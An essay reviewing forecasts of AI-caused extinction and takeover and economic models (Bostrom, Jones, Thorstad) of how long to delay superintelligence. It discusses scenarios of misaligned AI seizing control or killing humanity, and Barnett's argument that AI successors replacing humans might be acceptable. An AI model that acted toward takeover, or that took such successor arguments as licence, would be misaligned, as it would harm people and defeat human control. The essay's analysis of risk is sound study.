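AI researchers know about AI, but most have no particular skill at prediction. To combine the two kinds of expertise, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and offered prizes for accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to converge on good estimates through debate but failed to converge.

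At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The specialists put that at 12% and the superforecasters at about 2%, so both groups thought a disaster with survivors was much more likely than extinction.

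The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt in April and May 2023, with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other.

The two groups came much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group then gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. So the sceptics also saw a substantial risk of serious harm from AI, but they thought it would take longer to arrive or would stop short of an existential catastrophe. The disagreement over timing still matters for policy, because a danger several centuries away is a poor reason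 to slow development now.

A more recent forecast falls between the two sides. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 of those percentage points.

### What named people said in 2026

On 9 September Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quotes this post and the one by Jacob Coxon that prompted it. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction by 2036, while Coxon warned about the end of the decade (2030) and gave no number. Because Martin describes Hubinger as echoing Coxon's claim, a reader could easily conclude that someone at Anthropic expects a 10% chance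 of extinction by 2030, but neither researcher gave that estimate.

Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He gives no date for this, but thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He says that he doesn't claim the number is precise, and that it reflects how many basic questions about AI remain unresolved.

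Paul Christiano helped develop the standard method of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In his opening statement at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By this he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but he did not say that everyone would. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip".

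A week later Christiano said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows, but that is a forecast of AI's capabilities, not of harm.

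| Person and month in 2026 | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | Everyone dies | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Irving, October | Everyone dies | No date given | About 50% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Three years, at full speed | About 50% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |

Ryan Greenblatt guesses that one takeover in four would kill everyone, which gives a rough way to compare these estimates. If he is right, Christiano's roughly 50% chance of a takeover in the next three years implies about a 12% chance of a takeover in that period that ends in extinction. That is close to Hubinger's figure and far from Irving's, although Irving also said roughly 50%. Reporting Christiano's number as the chance that everyone dies would overstate that chance fourfold.

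A risk estimate can look too small if the period it covers is left out. For example, if the yearly risk of a takeover stayed at 10%, the risk over three years would be 27%. Christiano expects much of the danger to come after the first year.

Lists of people's "p(doom)", their personal probability of disaster, usually leave out all of these details. The 46% that Grey and Segerie list for Christiano is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for an AI takeover at the time was 22%. The same list gives Amodei 10–25%, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that something might go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive.

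### Who gets asked

A group's estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on how its members were selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023. The slightly different wording and the large advances in AI between the two polls may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably also more worried about it than those who don't.

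Professional groups have the same problem. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and one respondent put extinction itself below 10%. Few people make a career of preventing a disaster they think very unlikely, so a high figure from this group is to be expected. Ordinary AI researchers are probably biased the other way, since someone who expected AI to kill everyone might well have chosen another field.

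Experts also differ in how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning about them might make these experts worry more, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

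Departures may skew opinion among the staff who remain at AI companies. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Irving said that staff at the leading laboratories are more confident than he is that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to superintelligence. He suggested that this might be an "evaporative cooling effect", in which the most worried researchers leave and those who remain are, on average, more confident. Coxon's resignation fits this pattern. But some people join these companies because they fear AI and want to make it safer, so the average view among safety staff could be biased in either direction.

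Asking AIs instead of people probably doesn't avoid human biases. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%. They agreed with each other far more than the researchers had, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. If so, their agreement adds almost nothing to the human estimates.

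### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash because there have been millions of crashes. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, even if none like it ever has, because physicists have tested the theory that predicts its path. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar past events or tested theory to use, so they rely on personal judgment, and none of them has the good record on similar questions that might justify trusting it.

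Superforecasters have good records on other questions, mostly ones settled within a few years, but these records are weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, there is still a 37% chance that none happens. The result would then look the same as if each true chance had been one in a million.

Gold (2026) made a similar argument about Hubinger's post in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. During the Covid pandemic, he argues, epidemiologists could study infected populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but Hubinger's 10% isn't based on any data or model. Gold worries that the public will mistake a number from Anthropic's head of alignment science for a measurement. He doesn't object to warnings that leave out a figure.

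These points are largely right, but they count against low numbers as much as high ones. The superforecasters' 0.38% has no better foundation than Hubinger's 10%. A government that refuses to name any probability still has to decide whether companies may train the next model. If it lets them, it is acting as though stopping them would remove too little risk to be worthwhile.

The decision does not require a precise estimate, however. One can ask how large the risk would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile, and then whether the real risk is plausibly that large. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes a similar approach and examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

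Suppose, as an illustration, that a safety test would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. To support the test, someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% would have to believe it removes about a fortieth of the risk, while Irving would have to believe it removes 1/5,000. Both could support it even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred. But if a long halt to AI development were worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by two percentage points, someone who accepts the 0.38% would have to reject it, because the whole risk is smaller than that, while Irving might still accept it. Uncertainty about the numbers is therefore less of an obstacle to measures that impose a small burden than to those that impose a large one.

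This method lowers the threshold as the perceived stakes rise. Critics can fairly object that nobody can reliably tell a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk, so a policy that depends on the difference depends on a guess. Irving's 50% is open to another objection, to the extent that it expresses ignorance. Having no idea whether something will happen does not make it 50% likely. If it did, every disaster that nobody understood would have a 50% chance of happening.

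Irving argues more persuasively that people should not expect the main disagreements to be settled before it is too late to change course. Waiting for better evidence makes sense if it will arrive in time. Near misses like the July incident may provide some evidence, but people will never have a record of human extinctions to learn from.

The surveys also do not estimate how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. AI Impacts did ask researchers whether faster or slower progress over the following five years would be better for humanity, and they disagreed.

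## What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. If a superintelligence could cure much of what kills them, each year of delay would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths. These deaths are probably the largest part of C, the value lost by delaying. Anyone who wants to slow AI development has to weigh them against the lives that a slowdown might save.

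Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate how long people should be willing to wait for superintelligence. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe.

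His calculations use a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist or will exist anyway. He leaves future generations for separate work, and including them could change the answer completely.

### A longer life or none

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. If people launch it, there is a probability x that everyone dies immediately. He also needs four other quantities:

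- m0 is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence.
- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch.
- q0 is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- q1 is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the yearly chance of dying stays constant at m, people live another 1/m years on average. Never launching therefore gives q0/m0 years of life, adjusted for quality, and launching gives (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better when

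x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

Bostrom puts average remaining life today at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If quality of life stays the same, the comparison depends only on life expectancy, which an immediate launch would raise as long as its chance of killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

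The high threshold depends almost entirely on a cure for ageing. If AI only raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom also assumes that everyone benefits. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest lived as long as they do now, the threshold based on average life expectancy would still be 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives with no prospect of living longer.

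The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is also unrealistic, because most people who want a slowdown still want it built later. Bostrom thinks even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually.

### How long to wait

Suppose the risk of extinction is P0 today and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate k, so that after t years it is P0·e^(−kt). (A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a k of about 0.105.) If people launch after t years, their expected remaining life is

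E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P0·e^(−kt))/m1

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The part after it multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds, and then by the years of life that a success would bring. E(t) is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

If the risk is already lower than this, they should launch immediately. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about k times its current level, but a fraction m0 of people would die during that year and miss the benefits of a successful launch. Once the risk is low enough, those deaths outweigh the extra safety.

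Suppose m0 is 1/40, m1 is 1/1,400 and the starting risk is 50%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%, the target is about 19% and people should wait about 9 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, the target is 69%, which is already above the starting risk, so they should not wait.

These figures and those in the table are calculations from Bostrom's model. Each cell shows how long it is best to wait and, in brackets, the risk at which people should launch.

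| Yearly fall in risk | If 2.5% of people die each year | If 0.75% of people die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait (69%) | 26 years (39%) |
| 5% | 9 years (32%) | 29 years (12%) |
| 10% | 9 years (19%) | 20 years (6%) |
| 50% | 4 years (3%) | 6 years (1%) |

Bostrom points out that the longest waits are justified when safety progress is moderate. A short wait removes most of the danger if progress is very fast, and people gain little by waiting if it is very slow.

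The right-hand column matters because Bostrom's death rate is too high for the near future. Each day 170,000 people die, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Bostrom's m0 of 1/40 means that 2.5% die each year, more than three times as many. He chose it to give the right average remaining lifespan, but the actual yearly rate among people alive today will start near 0.75% and rise over the coming decades as they age. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is therefore between 9 and 20 years.

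People would also lose less than one might expect by waiting longer than is optimal in the model. In the same example, with Bostrom's own death rate, an immediate launch gives an expected 700 years of life, waiting 9 years gives about 910, and waiting 20 years gives about 813. The last 11 years of waiting would shorten people's expected lifespan by about a tenth but cut the risk of extinction from 19% to 6%. Someone who cared even modestly about anything besides the lifespans of people alive today might gladly accept this.

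Cures would take time to test and distribute, even if a superintelligence found them immediately. That makes little difference to how long it is best to wait before launching, because each year of waiting would still delay every later cure by a year. Adding a ten-year gap between launch and cures to the 10% example lowers the target risk by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Bostrom also has a more complicated version in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists. This version often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deployment.

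### Impatience, caution and the worse off

Many people value a year of life in the distant future less than the next year. If they discount the future by 3% a year, centuries of extra life lose much of their value, but the danger of dying soon matters nearly as much as before. The best wait before launch then rises from about 9 years to 11 in the 10% example, and from zero to about 29 years in the 1% example.

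A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If that life is twice as good as the present one, and people still discount at 3%, the best wait in the 10% example falls to about 7 years, and in the 1% example people should again launch immediately. But people have to survive the launch to enjoy what comes after it, so in the 10% example they should wait while the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards.

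People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom models this caution by assuming that each extra year adds less value than the one before. Using a typical figure from health economics, he finds that the best waits get somewhat longer. In the 10% example, with discounting and a doubled quality of life, the best wait rises from about 7 years to between 8 and 9.

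However, the figure he uses implies that people are fairly willing to risk their lives. Without discounting, it would mean that someone with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and a little over 100 more years. Many people would surely refuse. The estimates come from studies of ordinary lifespans, and it is doubtful that they apply to a 1,400-year life.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can probably wait 20 years, but a cancer patient may die within a year. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worse off would favour an earlier launch.

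Whether the young or the old have the stronger claim depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom rejects the view that the young do because a person who has lived 70 years has already had a full life, while dying at 20 is much sadder. That view would favor delay, since the young have more reason to wait. But people may want less time in old age mainly because old age is now so often painful and lonely, and AI might change that. Even today, many old people put a high value on staying alive. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

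### How much risk wealth and longer lives would justify

AI might make people much richer as well as healthier, and a delay would postpone both. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth.

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones chose the 1% figure for illustration. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop using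 AI.

How long people should use the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, people should use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, while accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly extinction risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

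Jones then considers a one-off risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10% a year, first with the death rate unchanged and then with it halved.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
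| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Economists often use a γ above 1, and at such values greater wealth justifies little risk of extinction. If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people would be risking years of life to gain years of life. This supports Bostrom's focus on medicine, but Jones's thresholds are still far below 97%. Jones assumes that AI only doubles life expectancy, from 100 years to 200, while Bostrom assumes that it multiplies remaining life by 35. Jones also discounts the future.

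In both models, waiting does not make AI safer. Jones acknowledges that a delay might be best while safety work is still lowering the risk. His simplest model also has no economic growth without AI. Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* (2024) to allow for some, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

### What people should pay for safety

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether to require safer roads or cleaner air. American agencies use around $10 million per life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000.

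Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison is rough, as he says, and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. But it shows that people will accept large economic losses to avoid a risk smaller than many estimates of the risk from AI.

How much to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which enough spending could eliminate. He also assumes that spending an entire year's output would remove half of that avoidable risk, and he gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American per year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

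Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Spending nothing is best if the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same. It would probably also be best if the superforecasters are right that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.38%, because only part of that risk falls within the next ten years.

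The least certain estimate here is the effect of spending, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces extinction risk. But the general conclusion does not depend on Jones's exact figures. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters.

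Jones's paper is about spending money to reduce risk rather than delaying AI, and the trade-offs can differ greatly. At $10 million per life, cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth up to $10,000 per American. If people achieve this by funding research, they only have to compare that value with what the research costs. If they achieve it by delaying an AI that would have prevented nearly all deaths, they must also count the people who die during the delay. At a death rate of 0.75% a year, about as many people would die in seven weeks as the lower risk would save in expectation. Measures that make AI safer without delaying medical progress are therefore much easier to justify on a person-affecting view.

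### One percentage point a year

People who care mainly about those alive today sometimes use a simpler rule. They would support slowing AI only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, because about 1% of people die each year.

One objection is that a society that consistently followed this rule would probably destroy itself. It would accept a 1% chance of extinction every year in return for faster progress, and its chance of dying out within a century would be 63%.

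Defenders of the rule reply that people would not face the same choice every year. If a superintelligence ended most disease and ageing, there would be few deaths left to prevent by taking further risks. Someone who wants as many people as possible to live for a thousand years would also have no reason to keep taking risks if there were a safer way to achieve that. This is a good reply if AI is a unique case, as it probably is for ageing, but the objection would apply again if other dangerous technologies later offered similar benefits.

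The rule also allows more delay than it might seem to. Suppose someone thinks that ten years of work, using AIs no more capable than top human experts, would cut the risk of extinction from 40% to 20%. The risk would fall by an average of two percentage points a year, so the rule would easily allow the delay. The case for delay is even stronger if those AIs could help cure diseases in the meantime. At least one defender of the rule would support a delay of about ten years for reasons like these, but thinks governments and companies are very unlikely to delay that long.

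But under this rule, the years of delay cannot exceed the percentage points of risk, even if the delay removes the risk completely. A person who puts the risk at 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, could accept at most ten years, and someone who puts it at the superforecasters' 0.38% could accept less than five months. The rule would allow the very long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want only if the risk were as high as they believe and the halt greatly reduced it.

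### What Bostrom's critics dispute

Critics have attacked Bostrom for counting only the length and quality of existing people's lives. People also want their children to grow up, their culture to survive and the world not to end, and some want to keep living in a world they understand. A doctor who recommended surgery without asking what the patient wanted would make a similar mistake.

Bostrom thinks that people's concerns for their families may roughly cancel out, because those who worry about their grandchildren have a reason to wait and those who worry about their parents have a reason to hurry. He told critics that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more plausible ethical view, and he thinks it is worth working out what each part implies.

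That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but Bostrom's surgery metaphor is much more memorable than his caveats. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and finds this abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong.

Others find the 97% threshold monstrous. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests treating the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Hardly anyone would accept this deal, although the arithmetic is the same as for a 97% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom replied that the threshold was meant to show only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people at random may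 be morally different from allowing a risky technology to continue, and that the critic's example would create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. These replies are fair, but they also show that life expectancy alone is a poor basis for the decision.

Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity in expectation. Under the suggestion in Bostrom's footnote, a 50% chance of a takeover would then count as a risk of only 25%, and the best wait in the 10% example would fall from about 9 years to 3. But this also treats everyone who survives a takeover as if they had gained the 1,400 years. Survivors might not get those years, and could even have lives worse than death. Some critics fear a similar result if powerful people controlled the AI and used it to dominate everyone else. If outcomes worse than death are at all likely, Bostrom's basic models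 overstate the risk worth accepting, because they leave such outcomes out.

Some have also objected to the figure of 1,400 years, since a million years would have made an immediate launch look even better. Bostrom conceded that he chose the number somewhat arbitrarily, but pointed out that in his fuller models, which include discounting and caution, waiting can still be best even if people would live for a billion years afterwards.

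The most practically important objection is that AI may not be the only way to live much longer. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and companies spend far more on AI than anyone spends on longevity research. Some critics also suggest preserving people's bodies or brains at death so that later technology might revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in either area would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but he notes that longevity research has moved slowly and that very few people have chosen to be preserved. He does not estimate how likely a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a paper about how long to wait.

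A medical breakthrough could justify a longer delay. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching a superintelligence, because that wait would carry a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

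## Whether the loss of future generations settles the question

On the person-affecting view, the deaths of about 62 million people each year count heavily against delay. On the impersonal view, lives that might never begin also matter. If humanity survives, those lives could so outnumber the people alive today that even a slightly better chance of survival would justify decades of delay. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, argue for slowing AI on these grounds.

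### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts with an apparent case for hurrying. Our local supercluster of galaxies has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling them. If computers powered by the stars could run digital minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible no matter who has it, might conclude that speeding up technology matters more than almost anything else.

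Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or delay progress only by years or decades. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally good. A delay of t years then loses t billionths of its value, while extinction loses all of it. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than t/1,000,000,000, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years" and concludes that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed.

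The deaths that dominated the person-affecting calculation hardly matter here. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay at today's rate. Even if each of them lost 1,400 years of life, the total would be less than Bostrom thinks humanity loses in a thousandth of a second by not having settled the stars. (He used "astronomical waste" for this cost of delay, but *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the term, explains that writers now usually mean the loss from extinction.)

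The argument depends on adding up well-being across huge populations and giving distant years nearly the same weight as this one. Bostrom thinks it still holds with some discounting of the future, but the rate matters a great deal. At 3% a year, a rate he used in some of his 2026 calculations, the whole billion years count for only about 33 of today's years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about four months.

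The arithmetic also applies if a slowdown would raise the risk. An increase of even a thousandth of a percentage point would do more harm than 10,000 years of faster progress would do good. The size of the future therefore makes it very important to know whether a slowdown would lower the risk, but it isn't evidence either way.

### When to stop waiting

Even someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival should not wait forever to launch superintelligence. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity first, and an aligned superintelligence could help prevent such disasters. In a simple model where a successful launch secures humanity's future and a failed one ends it, the best policy is to wait as long as the relative increase in the chance of success from waiting another year exceeds the chance that something else destroys humanity during that year.

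Let b be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and let the risk from launching fall at a continuous rate k. The best time to launch is when that risk reaches

b/(b + k)

This is the formula from Bostrom's model for people alive today, with two changes. The yearly risk that humanity ends replaces the yearly risk that a person dies, and the risk after a successful launch is zero.

Suppose b is 0.1% a year, the extinction risk assumed in the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate economics. Suppose also that launching now would carry a 50% risk, and that this risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year would cut the risk to 45% and raise the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, which is a hundred times the risk from waiting. Once the launch risk is down to about 1%, another year adds only about 0.1% to the chance of success, which no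 longer outweighs the risk from waiting. The best time to launch is therefore after about 38 years, compared with 9 in Bostrom's version, and more than two billion people would die in the meantime.

If safety research lowered the risk by only 1% a year, the best wait would be 170 years. Under Bostrom's version, it would be best to launch immediately in that case, so the two views differ most when progress on safety is slow.

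The answer also depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. If b were 1% a year, the best wait in the first example would fall from 38 years to 17. Slowing down is least attractive when humanity has already built other dangerous technologies, because a delay means living with them for longer.

A government that feared for its own survival might use a higher b than humanity should. If it faced a 1% yearly risk of being destroyed in a war, for example, it would launch once the risk from AI fell to about 9%, though humanity would do better to wait until that risk was about 1%. A safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then make everyone less safe, because this government would launch instead of waiting.

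### Whether AI successors would be as good

The calculations so far have treated extinction as the end of everything valuable, but if AIs killed everyone, they might build a civilisation of their own. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to the idea that digital minds should take over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that such ideas have gradually gained momentum.

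Matthew Barnett does not want AIs to kill people, but he challenges the usual longtermist case for delay. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the universe empty, whereas misaligned AIs might fill it with thinking beings. A utilitarian who is impartial between species should care about those beings' well-being as much as ours. Barnett compares AIs replacing humans to one generation of humans replacing another. He concludes that people who treat extinction by AI like an asteroid strike are usually relying on an unstated preference for the human species.

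Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could have other reasons for delay. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he concedes that his argument would be much weaker if alignment work made future beings more likely to be conscious. An AI that plans and talks but experiences nothing would have no well-being, and a universe full of such AIs might be worth no more than an empty one. Barnett answers that many people in this debate think the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, so they can't simply assume that AIs would lack it.

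That is a fair reply to anyone who is sure that AIs would have no experiences. But doubt about whether they would is enough to restore most of Bostrom's argument. Let w be the expected value of an AI civilisation as a share of the value of one that humans control or willingly hand on. Extinction by AI loses 1 − w of the future's value. If w is 50%, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies five million years of delay instead of ten million, and if w is 90%, it still justifies a million. Barnett's argument makes much difference to the decision only if w is extremely close to 100%, or above it.

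Barnett thinks an AI civilisation might turn out better or worse than ours, and he considers the uncertainty symmetrical. His reasons are that most humans aren't utilitarians, AIs learn their moral concepts from human writing, and there could be far more AIs than people.

One critic in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects nearly all the value in a rich future to come from people deliberately trying to create it, because beings designed to have wonderful lives could be much better off than beings that exist to do a job. These people need not be a majority. If 90% of humanity's wealth were spent competing for status, much of it might go to things like land on Earth, and the other 10% could buy most of the computing power cheaply. The critic also expects thoughtful humans to agree with each other more than with AIs, whose values training may have distorted in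 odd ways. Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly. But selfish beings have no particular reason to create many others, which matters a lot if the value of the future depends on how many beings exist.

Neither side can show what AIs would want after a takeover. The critic's argument still seems stronger, because some humans already want to create good lives on a vast scale, while no one knows whether misaligned AIs would. An AI that had learned to seek high scores, for instance, would have no obvious reason to make anyone happy.

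Others reject Barnett's standard of value. They care about what humans value, and see no reason to be neutral between that and whatever values an AI has. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to show how arbitrary this preference is. But North Americans have a great deal in common with other people, as parents do with their children, and it is unclear how much of that an AI would share.

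The comparison between generations also ignores the killing in an AI takeover, since children don't normally kill their parents to take their place. Barnett agrees that the death of everyone alive would be a disaster, but he weighs it against the deaths that AI medicine could prevent. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and would object to a takeover even if the killers went on to live very good lives.

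Even people who would welcome AI successors may have a reason to slow down. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing over to AIs that reflect carefully on moral questions, partly because such AIs would be less likely to make terrible moral mistakes. If some successors would be much better than others, choosing well matters and might take time.

### Surviving one danger to face the next

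David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the more dangerous the future is, the less people gain by surviving any one danger, because humanity may escape extinction this century only to go extinct in the next. His objection does not depend on what AIs are like.

In his simplest model, each century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

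v(1 − r)/r

If r, the constant risk of extinction per century, is 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks, is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. At a constant 20% risk, a cut of one percentage point this century is worth five years of human existence, far fewer than Bostrom's ten million.

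Thorstad also considers futures that improve. If the value of a century grew in proportion to the number of centuries survived, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth half a century. If it grew with the square of that number, the same cut would be worth 4.5 centuries. Without growth, making that cut in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

The main reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for a weekend and should do a great deal to survive. The other is in danger for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of human existence.

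| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

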